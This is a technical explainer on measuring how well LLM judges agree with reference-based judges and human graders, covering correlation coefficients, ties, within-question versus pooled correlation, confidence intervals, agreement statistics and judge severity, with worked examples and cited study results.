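*When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026) estimated how often a reference-based judge makes mistakes on short factual questions. Across 624 answers, a pass-or-fail judge passed 5 wrong answers and failed 66 correct ones. Most of the correct answers it failed were marked wrong because the references were incomplete.

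They then drew 998 new answers from an existing dataset and had annotators label 400 of them by looking up the facts, without seeing the references. The judge gave wrong answers an average score of 0.027 out of 1, but it marked correct answers down by an average of 0.198. The dataset's own labels, which also depended on the references, were too strict as well. About 30% of the answers labeled incorrect in the dataset were factually correct, while only about 4% of those labeled correct were wrong.

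*Beyond Case Law* (2026) found a similar imbalance in the grading of answers to questions about statutes. In 10.8% of cases the judge failed an answer that people accepted, and in 0.9% it passed one that they rejected. Some of the failed answers were consistent with the facts but less specific than the judge required.

A pass from a reference-based judge is therefore much stronger evidence than a fail. Feng and colleagues built a grader that uses this difference. It accepts any answer that matches a reference and otherwise consults facts retrieved using only the question, so that the answer can't influence the evidence. It fell short by only 0.082 on correct answers, but it gave wrong ones somewhat more credit than the plain judge (0.073).

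Strict errors limit how closely a good reference-free judge can correlate with B. Suppose 70 of 100 answers are correct, and B fails 14 of the correct answers and passes one of the wrong ones. These error rates are close to those that Feng and colleagues measured. A reference-free judge that got all 100 verdicts right would have a correlation of only 0.71 with B, while one that made the same 15 mistakes as B would have a correlation of 1.

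### One good answer among many

No reference can list every acceptable summary or essay. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* tested how this affects a judge of news summaries. Human annotators had already marked which sentences in the summaries contained factual errors, and each article came with a human-written reference summary. Gemini 2.5 Flash looked for errors in the same summaries under four conditions: with no other text, with the reference summary, with the article, and with both. The prompts were otherwise identical. The judge ran three times in each condition, and an error counted if any run reported it.

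With no other text, the judge flagged 93% of the faulty sentences but also 80% of the sound ones. It correctly passed only 20% of the sound sentences, so its balanced accuracy was (0.93 + 0.20)/2 = 0.565, barely better than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

| Added to the prompt | Faulty sentences flagged | Sound sentences flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93% | 80% | 0.565 |
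| Reference summary | 95% | 85% | 0.552 |
| Article | 84% | 31% | 0.769 |
| Article and reference summary | 93% | 70% | 0.618 |

Giving the judge the article raised its precision, the share of flagged sentences that really were faulty, from 0.544 to 0.739, but adding a correct reference summary lowered it to 0.579, which undid 82% of the gain. Two reruns gave nearly the same balanced accuracy for the judge with both texts (0.619 and 0.627), so this is unlikely to be a fluke, but the result comes from one judge and one collection of summaries.

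The judge probably relied on the reference even when it had the article, because comparing two short summaries is easier than searching a long text for evidence. True sentences that the reference didn't cover then looked unsupported. On the single-answer questions in the same study, the reference helped partly because a correct answer repeats it, but the judge also caught slightly more of the wrong answers with the reference (88.2%) than with the relevant background knowledge (85.0%).

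A reference-based judge that doesn't see the article is a poor yardstick for summaries, and a high correlation with it would not show that a judge without the reference is reliable. The judge with the reference wrongly flagged 85% of the sound sentences and the judge without the reference flagged 80%, so both wrongly flagged at least 65% of them.

Essays are harder still, because even the human standard may be unstable. In a study by Yeadon and colleagues, five experienced markers graded the same 55 scripts of short physics essays. The average correlation between any two markers was 0.054, so there was hardly any common ranking for the models to match. Giving the models examples of marked essays brought their marks much closer to the human average, but they still didn't rank the scripts as the humans did.

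### When a low correlation is the yardstick's fault

The reference-based judge is most accurate when a question has one short, verified, current answer. A low correlation with it is then good evidence against the reference-free judge. The evidence is much weaker when a model wrote the references and nobody checked them, when several answers are acceptable, or when the models under test are strong enough to be right where the references are wrong.

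The scores alone often don't show which judge is wrong. The reference-free judge may score answers higher because it is lenient and passes wrong ones, or because the reference is incomplete and the reference-based judge fails correct ones. Someone has to read the answers to find out, as Palani and Setlur did with their charts.

Judging by the physics audit, questions that a strong model fails on every attempt are a good place to start. But reading only the answers on which two graders disagree will miss those that both graded wrongly. Feng and colleagues avoided this by labelling all 167 answers on which their grader disagreed with any of three reference-based judges, plus a random 233 of the other 831. They gave each of the 233 more weight, to represent similar unlabelled answers, and used the results to estimate every grader's error rate over the whole set.

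## Measuring the correlation between two judges

The usual check reduces two columns of scores, F and B, to one number, which evaluators can calculate in several ways. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2024) count twelve in *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation*, from three coefficients and four ways of grouping the scores. They used each one to rank 32 automatic metrics by how well the metrics matched human ratings of news summaries, and no two produced the same ranking. Changing the grouping made more difference than changing the coefficient.

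### Three coefficients

Pearson's r measures how close the pairs of scores come to lying on a straight line. If B̄ and F̄ are the two judges' average scores, then

r = Σ(Bᵢ − B̄)(Fᵢ − F̄) / √(Σ(Bᵢ − B̄)² × Σ(Fᵢ − F̄)²).

The numerator is large when both judges score the same answers above their own averages, and the denominator keeps r between −1 and 1. Adding two points to every F, or halving the differences between the F values, leaves r unchanged.

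Spearman's ρ (rho) is Pearson's r computed on ranks instead of scores, so it ignores how far apart the scores are. Tied answers share the average of their ranks. Without ties, ρ equals 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between the two judges' ranks for an answer and n is the number of answers.

Kendall's τ (tau) counts pairs of answers. Let C be the number of pairs that both judges put in the same order, D the number they put in opposite orders, and n₀ = n(n − 1)/2 the number of all pairs. The common version, tau-b, also adjusts for the pairs that each judge ties, t_B and t_F:

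τ_b = (C − D) / √((n₀ − t_B)(n₀ − t_F)).

Every wrongly ordered pair counts the same, whether the two scores differ by one point or by eight.

Here are six invented answers with both judges' scores:

| Answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 9 |
| F | 6 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| Rank under B | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Rank under F | 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 4 | 5.5 | 5.5 |

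The products of the deviations add up to 16, and the squared deviations add up to 37.5 for B and 7.33 for F, so r = 16/√(37.5 × 7.33) = 0.96. The same formula applied to the ranks gives ρ = 0.97. Of the 15 pairs, both judges order 13 the same way and F ties the other two, so τ_b = 13/√(15 × 13) = 0.93. All three coefficients are close to 1 even though F's scores are more than two points higher than B's on average, because none of them depends on absolute scores.

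The coefficients don't always agree this well. Suppose five models have average scores of 7.0, 7.1, 7.2, 7.3 and 7.4 under B and the reverse under F, and a sixth, much weaker model averages 3 under both. Then r is 0.99 and ρ is −0.14. The sixth model is so far from the others that it almost alone determines the straight line used for r, but it is only one of the six ranks used for ρ. Gao and colleagues cite earlier work that found the same distortion in machine translation. On the same data, τ is also usually smaller than ρ, so a τ of 0.56 in one paper isn't necessarily worse than a ρ of 0.72 in another.

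### Ties

Suppose F had only two grades, "poor" for the scores of 6 and 7 above and "good" for 8 and 9. It would still never place a worse answer above a better one, but r would fall to 0.87, ρ to 0.88 (the shortcut formula is no longer exact and gives 0.89) and τ_b to 0.77. τ_b falls the most because F now ties six of the 15 pairs. If B also used two grades, with the cut between 5 and 6, all three coefficients would be 1. A coarse scale therefore tends to lower the correlation when only one judge uses it, but can raise it when both do, because it can hide their disagreements. When both judges only pass or fail answers, the three coefficients are always equal.

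Papers that report "Kendall's tau" may also treat ties differently. In the example with two grades for F, dividing C − D by all 15 pairs gives 0.60, and dividing it by only the untied pairs gives 1.00. *Ties Matter* (2023) lists the variants that WMT, a yearly machine translation contest, has used over time.

Judges can give tied scores even on a fine scale because they use only some of its values. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) asked GPT-5 for scores from 0 to 100 and got only about 20 different values. When two answers to a question were of similar quality, GPT-5 gave them the same score 66.5% of the time. It ordered 67.6% of the untied pairs correctly, but counting ties as coin flips lowers its accuracy to 55.2%. When asked to compare the tied answers directly, however, GPT-5 was right on 78.5% of the pairs.

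Some measures count ties as successes. *Evaluation-as-Search* (Khairy, Hosseinkashi and colleagues, 2026) reports how often its judge gave the better of two answers a higher or equal score. The rate was usually over 90%, but a judge that gave every answer the same score would reach 100%.

Averaging several scores from the same judge breaks ties because it produces fractional values such as 3.4. As Gao and colleagues averaged more scores, up to ten, the pooled Pearson and Spearman correlations with human ratings rose, while Kendall's tau hardly changed. Averaging also reduces noise, so the finer scale doesn't explain the whole rise.

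### Over all answers, within questions, or over models

An evaluator with several models' answers to many questions can correlate F with B in three main ways. A pooled item-level correlation puts all the answers into one list. A within-question correlation compares only answers to the same question and then combines the results. A system-level correlation averages each model's scores and then compares the averages. Papers use these names inconsistently. Gao and colleagues use "item level" to mean a separate correlation for each model across the questions, while in *Ties Matter* an "item" is the sentence to translate.

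Pooled correlations can be high simply because some questions are harder than others. Here is an example with three answers to each of two questions:

| Question | B | F |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 7, 8, 9 | 8, 9, 8 |
| Hard | 1, 2, 3 | 3, 2, 3 |

Within each question, the correlation between F and B is exactly zero, so F doesn't help choose among the answers. Across all six answers, r is 0.95, because F's scores reflect which question is hard. The rank coefficients are less inflated but still look fairly high, with ρ at 0.79 and τ_b at 0.64.

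In general, the pooled r is a weighted sum of two correlations:

r = r_between × √(b_B × b_F) + r_within × √(w_B × w_F).

Here r_between is the correlation between the judges' average scores for each question, and r_within is the correlation between their scores after subtracting those averages. Each b is the share of a judge's score variance that lies between questions, and each w is the share within questions.

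Landesberg measured both parts on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, each with four fairly similar answers, by comparing GPT-5's scores with quality labels supplied with the data. The pooled r between the scores and the labels was 0.47, but the within-question r was only 0.27. Between-question differences made up 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 81% of the variance in the labels. By the formula, the within-question part contributes 0.27 × √(0.26 × 0.19), or about 0.06 of the 0.47. The rest came from agreement about which prompts got good answers.

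Landesberg found a gap for all five judges in a smaller test on 500 prompts:

| Judge | Pooled r | Within-question r |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 |

Claude Sonnet 4 comes second by the pooled figure, but GPT-4.1-mini was slightly better at ordering answers to the same question.

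Translation researchers have built deliberately useless metrics to detect this problem. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025) describes these "sentinel" metrics, one of which scores a translation from the source text alone. Every translation of a sentence therefore gets the same score, whether it is good or bad. The metric may still have a positive pooled correlation with human ratings if it gives lower scores to sentences that are harder to translate. The pooled correlation of a reference-free judge would be raised in the same way if its scores mostly depended on how hard a question looks.

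A within-question correlation is undefined when a judge gives every answer to the question the same score, because the formula divides zero by zero. Dropping such questions makes a judge with many ties look better than it is. Landesberg's method keeps them by subtracting each question's average score and pooling what remains.

System-level correlations are often higher than item-level ones, because a judge's errors on single answers partly cancel in the averages. A survey of story generation, *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026), reports that LLM ratings correlate highly with human ratings when ranking systems, but only moderately to weakly on individual stories. In *FindLink* (2026), a judge's average scores for 12 systems correlated with those of human reviewers at r = 0.96. The judge still gave one system, Hunyuan-7B, an average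 of 2.25 out of 5, while the reviewers gave it 3.48.

Gao and colleagues recommend the pooled Pearson correlation, mainly because it is stable. When they randomly split the questions into two halves and ranked the 32 metrics on each half, Kendall's tau between the two rankings averaged 0.77 for the pooled r and 0.49 for the system-level ρ. But a stable measure can still be unsuitable for the task. The pooled r suits finding the worst answers to a stream of unrelated questions, where question difficulty is part of what the user wants to detect, but it can badly mislead someone choosing between answers to one question.

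### The spread of quality

Correlation also depends on how much the answers differ in quality, even if the judge's errors stay the same. Suppose that F equals B plus an unrelated error with a standard deviation of one point. If B has a standard deviation of s, then

r = s/√(s² + 1).

The correlation r is 0.89 when the answers vary widely in quality (s = 2), but falls to 0.45 when they are similar in quality (s = 0.5). Statisticians call this effect range restriction.

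Conversely, large differences in quality between answers can raise r. Landesberg's data included a deliberately bad fifth answer to each prompt, which the main analysis left out. Adding it raised GPT-5's pooled r from 0.47 to 0.82, although the judge was no better at telling the other four answers apart. Khairy and colleagues' test set for a judge of meeting assistants was similar. It contained a good answer to each question, a shallow one and one that a model had deliberately damaged, for instance by inventing a claim or swapping two speakers. On 90 answers to new questions, the judge's faithfulness scores correlated with those of three Claude Sonnet 4 judges at r = 0.80. Khairy and colleagues acknowledge that this figure mostly reflects the large gaps between the three kinds of answer.

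A correlation can fail to show how well a judge grades when the scores fall in a narrow range. *Human-Grounded Multimodal Benchmark with 900K-Scale Aggregated Student Response Distributions* (2026) used questions from Japan's national school tests and compared the accuracy that GPT-4o and human graders assigned to various models. The correlation was 0.90 in science, 0.60 in mathematics and about zero in Japanese. But Japanese had only four open-ended questions, and the human graders put the models' accuracy near 25%, so their scores varied little. GPT-4o may also have graded Japanese badly, but the correlation can't show whether it did.

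*Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) finds that judges are more accurate when the answers differ more in quality, and recommends choosing questions that produce a wide spread of answers. Landesberg recommends testing on answers as similar to each other as those the judge will face in use. A wide spread makes it easier to see whether a judge can order answers at all, but predicting how well it will do in use requires a realistic spread.

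Fixed pass marks for correlations don't account for how widely the test answers vary in quality. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) requires an r of at least 0.80 with human scores, which it calls "very strong", before it considers a judge further. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) rejects a judge only if the squared correlation is below 0.2, an r of about 0.45. The lower mark makes sense there because the judge supplements human ratings rather than replacing them. With either mark, an evaluator could turn a fail into a pass by adding terrible answers to the test.

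### Confidence intervals

A correlation from a small sample is uncertain, and the uncertainty isn't symmetrical, because r can't exceed 1. Fisher's transformation deals with this by stretching the scale near its ends:

z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)).

The error in z is roughly normal with a standard deviation of 1/√(n − 3). To get a 95% interval, we take z ± 1.96/√(n − 3) and convert both limits back to correlations with r = (e^(2z) − 1)/(e^(2z) + 1). For the six invented answers above, the interval around 0.96 runs from 0.71 to almost 1.

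In a system-level correlation, n is the number of models, no matter how many questions each one answered. This matters for *HoWToBench* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), one of the few direct comparisons of judges with and without references. It tested judges of Chinese writing, from fiction to contracts, using reference texts written mostly by professionals. Two judge models, one from DeepSeek and one from Google's Gemini family, scored texts by nine models, so n is 9. Each judge used, in turn, a plain prompt, a detailed rubric, and the paper's own method, Tree-of-Writing, which scores separate aspects of a text and combines them using explicit weights that a language model chooses for each writing task. The table gives the system-level ρ between each judge's scores and human ratings, not between judges with and without references.

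| Judge and method | With reference | Without reference |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, plain prompt | 0.717 | 0.383 |
| DeepSeek, rubric | 0.533 | 0.333 |
| DeepSeek, Tree-of-Writing | 0.750 | 0.733 |
| Gemini, plain prompt | 0.267 | 0.750 |
| Gemini, rubric | 0.733 | 0.600 |
| Gemini, Tree-of-Writing | 0.767 | 0.800 |

The paper concludes that plain and rubric-based judges get worse without a reference, while Tree-of-Writing does not. But Gemini with the plain prompt got much better without one. The correlations come from only nine models, or 36 pairs, which matches the reported values of tau (0.556 is 20/36 and 0.278 is 10/36). With nine models, an r of 0.70 has a 95% interval from about 0.07 to 0.93. The same method, which is only approximate for ρ, gives 0.10 to 0.94 for DeepSeek's ρ of 0.717 and −0.38 to 0.83 for its ρ of 0.383.

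These intervals overlap heavily, but the reference may still have made a difference, since both figures come from the same nine models and a paired comparison could be more sensitive. However, a single misplaced model can cause a change of this size. A judge that ranked the best model last and put the other eight in perfect order would have a ρ of only 0.40. Replacing the human references with texts by DeepSeek-V3 also raised Gemini's r with the plain prompt from 0.16 to 0.73. That could be a real effect of the references, but it is hard to distinguish from chance with only nine models.

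The bootstrap is an alternative to Fisher's formula that also works for ρ and τ. The evaluator draws questions at random from the test set, with repeats allowed, until the sample is as large as the test set, and recomputes the correlation. After a thousand or more rounds, the middle 95% of the correlations form the interval. All the answers to a question should stay together in the draw, because a judge that misunderstands the question will probably misjudge every answer to it. Landesberg resampled questions this way and got an interval of 0.23 to 0.30 for the within-question r of 0.27.

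Ignoring this dependence makes the interval too narrow. Khairy and colleagues report an r of 0.80 with a Fisher interval of 0.71 to 0.86, which treats the 90 answers as independent even though they were three answers to each of 30 questions. With n = 30, the interval would be 0.62 to 0.90, and the right width is probably between the two.

A bootstrap over questions shows how much a system-level correlation might change if the same models answered different questions. It doesn't account for the choice of models, so it can't show whether the judge would rank next year's models correctly. Only testing more models can help with that.

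### How many answers to score twice, and which ones

The table gives Fisher's 95% interval around an observed r of 0.80, assuming independent answers, such as one answer per question.

| Answers scored by both judges | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.34 to 0.95 |
| 30 | 0.62 to 0.90 |
| 50 | 0.67 to 0.88 |
| 100 | 0.72 to 0.86 |
| 300 | 0.76 to 0.84 |

Thirty answers are enough to reject a judge that is nearly useless, but not to tell a good judge from a mediocre one. About 100 answers seems a reasonable minimum for a pooled correlation, and increasing the number to 300 narrows the confidence interval by less than half. To show that the true correlation exceeds 0.80, an evaluator has to observe at least 0.86 with 100 answers, or 0.90 with 30. System-level claims are much harder to support, because few studies have even 30 models. With five models, an r of 0.90 has a confidence interval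 from 0.09 to 0.99.

*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) notes that there is very little guidance on how many human ratings to keep when switching to an LLM judge, and proposes collecting more of them for the types of evaluation where the judge's scores predict human ratings poorly. The same approach could work for collecting reference answers. If a judge is reliable on arithmetic but erratic on tax law, most of the new references should be for tax law. The evaluator then has to reweight the results to match the real mix of questions, or the correlation will reflect a set with too many tax questions.

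When the budget is very small, a random selection can easily be unrepresentative by bad luck. Unell, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Metric Match*, propose a way to reduce this risk with cheap scores from other models:

1. The judge and several other models score every answer.
2. The evaluator computes the judge's average correlation with the other models over the whole set.
3. A program draws 20 random subsets of the affordable size, and keeps the one in which this average correlation is closest to its value in the whole set.
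4. People score only the answers in that subset, and the evaluator computes the judge's correlation with them.

An evaluator could check a reference-free judge against a reference-based one by using other reference-free judges to help choose a subset of examples, then writing references only for that subset.

Unell and colleagues tested the method on summaries, stories and medical texts, with budgets of 5 to 50 human-scored answers out of 300. They used Spearman's and Kendall's correlations and two measures of agreement. Compared with choosing answers at random, the method reduced the average error of the estimates by 18.7% and needed 32.5% fewer human scores for the same accuracy. If each reference takes an hour, as in Krumdick and colleagues' finance set, this would save about 16 hours of work out of 50.

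The advantage is less dependable for someone who runs the check only once. Averaged over 40 trials, Metric Match had a smaller error than random selection in 83.8% of the combinations of judge, dataset and measure. In a single trial, its error was smaller only 53.8% of the time. The gain was largest at the smallest budgets, where every estimate is poor anyway. The method assumes that if a subset is typical of how the judge compares with other models, it is also typical of how the judge compares with people. Unell and colleagues suspect that this assumption fails where the method did worse than random selection.

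The chosen subset isn't a random sample, so the intervals described above don't strictly apply to it. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* requires random selection for this reason, and also requires tuning the judge's prompt on other data. Random selection is the safer choice when an evaluator must show that a correlation is above some threshold. Metric Match is better suited to rough estimates from 10 or 20 expensive answers.

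## Why judges that rank alike can still disagree on scores

For the six invented answers in the previous section, r was 0.96 even though F's scores averaged 2.17 points higher than B's. With a pass mark of 7, F passes five of the answers and B passes two. An evaluator who replaced B with F would report a pass rate of 83% instead of 33%.

### Measures of agreement

The simplest measure of agreement is the mean difference, the average of F − B, which shows how much more lenient or severe one judge is than the other. It can be close to zero when large positive and negative differences cancel out, so *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) also reports the mean absolute error, which averages the sizes of the differences. For the six answers, both measures are 2.17 because F is never below B.

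Bland and Altman (1986), in *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement*, proposed "limits of agreement", the mean difference plus and minus 1.96 standard deviations of the differences. About 95% of the differences fall between the limits if they follow a bell curve. They compared two meters that measure how fast a person can breathe out. The readings of 17 people, mostly between 400 and 650 litres per minute, correlated at 0.94, and the mean difference was only −2.1. But the limits ran from −80 to 76, which is too wide for clinical use. They advise deciding, before collecting any data, how large a difference would matter.

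Medical researchers adopted the method. The systematic review *Statistical Methods Used to Test for Agreement of Medical Instruments* found it in 85% of the agreement studies it covered. The method seems to be rare in work on LLM judges. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies, and its long table of the metrics they used doesn't include the method.

Cohen's kappa can also measure agreement on scores, but the plain version treats an 8 as equally wrong whether the other judge gave a 9 or a 2. Weighted kappa gives larger penalties to larger differences:

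κ_w = 1 − (average penalty for the two scores of the same answer) / (average penalty when each F is paired with every B).

The penalty is either the distance between the scores (linear weights) or its square (quadratic weights), and kappa depends heavily on this choice. For the six answers, kappa is 0.06 without weights, 0.24 with linear weights and 0.44 with quadratic ones. In *ERRORQUAKE* (2026), two judges rated the same 60,568 outputs on a nine-level scale, and their kappa was 0.285 with linear weights and 0.374 with quadratic ones.

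Some papers report how often two judges score within one level of each other, which is easy on a short scale. In *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2 were within one level 93% of the time on a four-level scale, but their weighted kappa was only 0.59. The paper attributes the low kappa partly to skewed labels. But GPT-4.1 was also the stricter judge, finding the problem under study in 30.9% of cases, compared with 20.4% for Kimi-K2.

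Lin's concordance coefficient, introduced in *A concordance correlation coefficient to evaluate reproducibility* (1989), measures how close the pairs of scores come to the line where F equals B. If s_BF is the covariance of the scores and s_B² and s_F² are their variances, then

ρ_c = 2s_BF / (s_B² + s_F² + (B̄ − F̄)²).

It is equal to r multiplied by a factor that is 1 only when both judges have the same average and the same spread. For the six answers, the factor is 0.45 and ρ_c is 0.44. (Quadratic-weighted kappa always gives the same number if the variances are calculated by dividing by n.)

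F's scores here are higher on average than B's and less spread out, covering three points where B's cover seven. The table shows the effect of correcting the average and then the spread.

| | F as given | F minus 2.17 | F also stretched to B's spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| r | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Limits of agreement | −1.0 to 5.3 | −3.1 to 3.1 | −1.4 to 1.4 |
| ρ_c | 0.44 | 0.71 | 0.96 |
| Answers at 7 or above (B: two) | 5 | 0 | 2 |

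Subtracting only the mean difference replaces three wrong passes with two wrong fails. *BenGER* (2026), a test of German legal reasoning, includes a separate kappa for the pass mark because a high correlation doesn't guarantee agreement on which answers pass. *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) recommends publishing the confusion matrix, which shows how often each combination of verdicts occurred, so that readers can calculate whichever measure they need.

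Comparing a rank correlation with an agreement coefficient can also show whether recalibration is likely to help. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, three judges scored 200 outputs on each metric. Their rank correlations were nearly identical to Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa, which was as low as 0.42 on one metric. If the judges had differed mainly in severity, the rank correlations would have been much higher than alpha. Instead, they disagreed about which outputs were better, and rescaling their scores cannot fix that disagreement.

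### Twelve judges, the same essays

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, preregistered the hypotheses and analysis rules, then measured the judges' severity against human marks on 2,377 student essays. Of these, 977 were Portuguese practice answers for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, and 1,400 were English essays from a public collection. Twelve judges from four companies scored the Portuguese essays, and eleven of them also scored the English ones. The judges had a rubric but no reference answer, and scored each essay at least three times.

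The table shows six of the judges on the Portuguese essays, which are scored from 0 to 1,000. The typical error is the square root of the average squared difference from the human mark. The last column shows this error after removing the judge's mean difference.

| Judge | Mean difference | r | Weighted kappa | Typical error | Without the mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 183 | 180 |
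| Nova 2 Lite | −23 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 165 | 163 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −56 | 0.51 | 0.36 | 170 | 161 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | 0.56 | 0.35 | 216 | 158 |
| Nova Lite | −148 | 0.47 | 0.18 | 216 | 157 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | 0.53 | 0.25 | 243 | 153 |

All twelve correlations with the human marks lay between 0.47 and 0.56, but the mean differences spanned 219 points. Opus 4.6 had the highest correlation but marked essays 147 points too low. Weighted kappa is sensitive to severity, but it also depends on how well the judge orders the essays, so readers can't infer a judge's severity from it. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 had almost the same kappa, although Opus was 91 points harsher.

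Eleven of the twelve judges were stricter than the human markers, whereas judges of factual answers are usually too lenient without a reference. The judges may be less strict than this suggests, because the human marks came from websites that correct practice essays, and little is known about the websites' markers. The 219-point gap between the judges doesn't depend on the human marks, though.

Two trained people had marked each English essay, and their averages differed by at most 1% of the scale. The LLM judges' averages differed by 15% to 33%, depending on the essay set. Severity also didn't carry over from one language to the other. Llama 3.3 70B, the only lenient judge in Portuguese, marked the English essays too low by 19% of the scale on average. Sonnet 4.6, the strictest in Portuguese, was in the middle of the group in English. Rewording the English rubric also changed the judges'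 severity ranking considerably (τ = 0.56), so an offset measured with one prompt may be wrong for another.

### When the provider updates the model

Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models, and severity shifted in all of them. The largest shift was in Sonnet 4.6, which marked the same Portuguese essays 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5 did, even though its correlation with human marks was slightly higher (0.53, up from 0.51). If a school switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two years, its pupils' average would fall by about three-quarters of a standard deviation even if they wrote equally well. Nova 2 Lite marked 125 points higher than Nova Lite.

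Weighted kappa clearly changed in four of the five pairs of versions, although Sunkavalli had predicted that updates would change severity but not kappa. A drop in kappa can therefore serve as a warning, but comparing average marks is more sensitive and shows the direction of the change. Scoring the same 20 essays with both versions was enough to detect four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time. Detecting the smallest shift, 19 points between two Opus versions, took about 100 essays.

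An evaluator therefore needs to compare F with B again after every update. The evaluator can't always keep using the old version. Sunkavalli lost access to Sonnet 4 partway through the study because the provider had classed it as a legacy model.

### What anchoring repairs

The obvious remedy for severity is anchoring. People score some of the essays, and the evaluator calculates the judge's mean difference from those human scores and subtracts it from all the judge's other scores. In an analysis added after registration, Sunkavalli tested this on essays that weren't used to calculate the difference.

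| Correction | Typical error, averaged over the judges |
|---|---|
| None | 191 |
| Mean difference, 10 human-scored essays | 167 |
| Mean difference, 30 essays | 162 |
| Mean difference, 100 essays | 160 |
| Mean and spread, 100 essays | 154 |

Most of the gain came from the first ten essays. A more flexible method, which matched the whole distribution of marks, did worse than the simple ones (178) because 100 essays were too few to fit it. Anchoring each version separately also removed the false 133-point decline, and the remaining error was at most 13 points in 95% of trials.

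But 160 points is still a large error. The human marks had a standard deviation of about 180 points, so someone who gave every essay the average mark would do only slightly worse. Some of the remaining error must come from inconsistency in the human marks. The rest comes from the judge scoring individual essays differently from the humans, which subtracting a constant can't correct.

The effect on pass/fail decisions was similar. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all the essays passed on the human marks but failed on Nova Lite's. Anchoring reduced this to 10%, but another 16% now failed on the human marks and passed on Nova Lite's, so Nova Lite still got roughly a quarter of the essays wrong.

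Anchoring can also change which judge is best. Sonnet 4.6 had the largest typical error of the twelve before correction and the smallest after it. Llama 3.3 70B, which was only 30 points off on average before correction, had the largest typical error afterward. An evaluator who chose the judge with the most accurate raw average would have picked one that was relatively bad at telling essays apart.

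### Stretched and compressed scales

A single correction works badly when a judge's severity varies along the scale. In the six-answer example, F scores the worst answers four points too high and the best one exactly right. Bland and Altman suggest plotting the difference between each pair of scores against their average, which shows this pattern as a slope. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* gives an example with a Spearman correlation of 0.94, in which the slope is visible in such a plot but not in an ordinary scatterplot of the same data.

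Sunkavalli's judges seemed to compress the scale in this way. On average, they marked the weakest fifth of the Portuguese essays 62 points too high and the strongest fifth 216 points too low. But even perfect judges would show this pattern to some extent, because of regression to the mean. Essays with the highest human marks include many that the marker overrated by chance, so any other marker will tend to score them lower.

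The English essays allowed a fairer test, because each had marks from two people. Sunkavalli grouped the essays by the first person's mark and compared the judges' scores with those of the second person, whose errors didn't affect the grouping. Compression remained in two of the four essay sets, disappeared in one and reversed in the other. Where compression is real, the judges score the weakest writers too high and the strongest too low.

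A judge can also exaggerate differences. For *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir et al., 2026), 47 business experts wrote 413 realistic management tasks, such as a staffing decision that has to go through a German works council. Two experts graded each model's answers without knowing which model had written them, and DeepSeek v4-Pro graded the same answers. The table gives the average rubric scores, on a scale from 1 to 5.

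| Model | Experts | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 4.14 | 4.54 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.91 | 4.11 |
| Opus 4.8 | 3.78 | 3.86 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.64 | 3.45 |
| GLM-5.2 | 3.41 | 3.22 |
| Mistral Large | 3.04 | 2.72 |

Both columns average 3.65, so comparing the means would not reveal a problem. They also rank the models in the same order, and r is 0.99. But DeepSeek's scores span 1.82 points, while the experts' span 1.10. Someone using DeepSeek's scores would overestimate how much better Fable 5 is than Mistral Large and put Mistral Large's average below 3, the rubric score that Arnal and colleagues required for a solved task.

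DeepSeek's rankings of the answers also matched an individual expert's (τ between 0.47 and 0.51) better than two experts' rankings matched each other (0.34 to 0.43). Arnal and colleagues call the stronger correlation an artifact of DeepSeek's more variable scores, but this can't be the whole explanation, because stretching a set of scores evenly changes neither τ nor r. More likely, DeepSeek separated the models more consistently from task to task, while each expert's ranking reflected more personal taste and chance. That would make DeepSeek a good judge of the models' usual order, though not of how far apart they are. Arnal and colleagues tested only this LLM judge, so other LLM judges may not exaggerate the gaps between models in the same way.

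### A correlation threshold plus an agreement test

*Judge's Verdict* describes a two-step test meant to catch judges that correlate well with people but score too harshly or leniently. In the study, 54 judges compared 1,994 answers with references and gave each answer no credit, half credit or full credit. Three people did the same task. To pass the first step, a judge needs a correlation of at least 0.80 with the average human score. The second step uses kappa, which averages 0.80 between the three people. A judge fails if its own average kappa with them is more than one standard deviation below that human average.

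Thirty-six judges passed the first step, and 27 of those passed the second. The paper concludes that correlation alone is insufficient. This is true in general, but these results are weak evidence for it. The 27 judges that passed both steps all had correlations of at least 0.826, and no other judge scored above 0.823, so a correlation threshold of 0.825 would have selected the same judges without any agreement test. The first step also did not affect the selection, since every judge it rejected would have failed the second.

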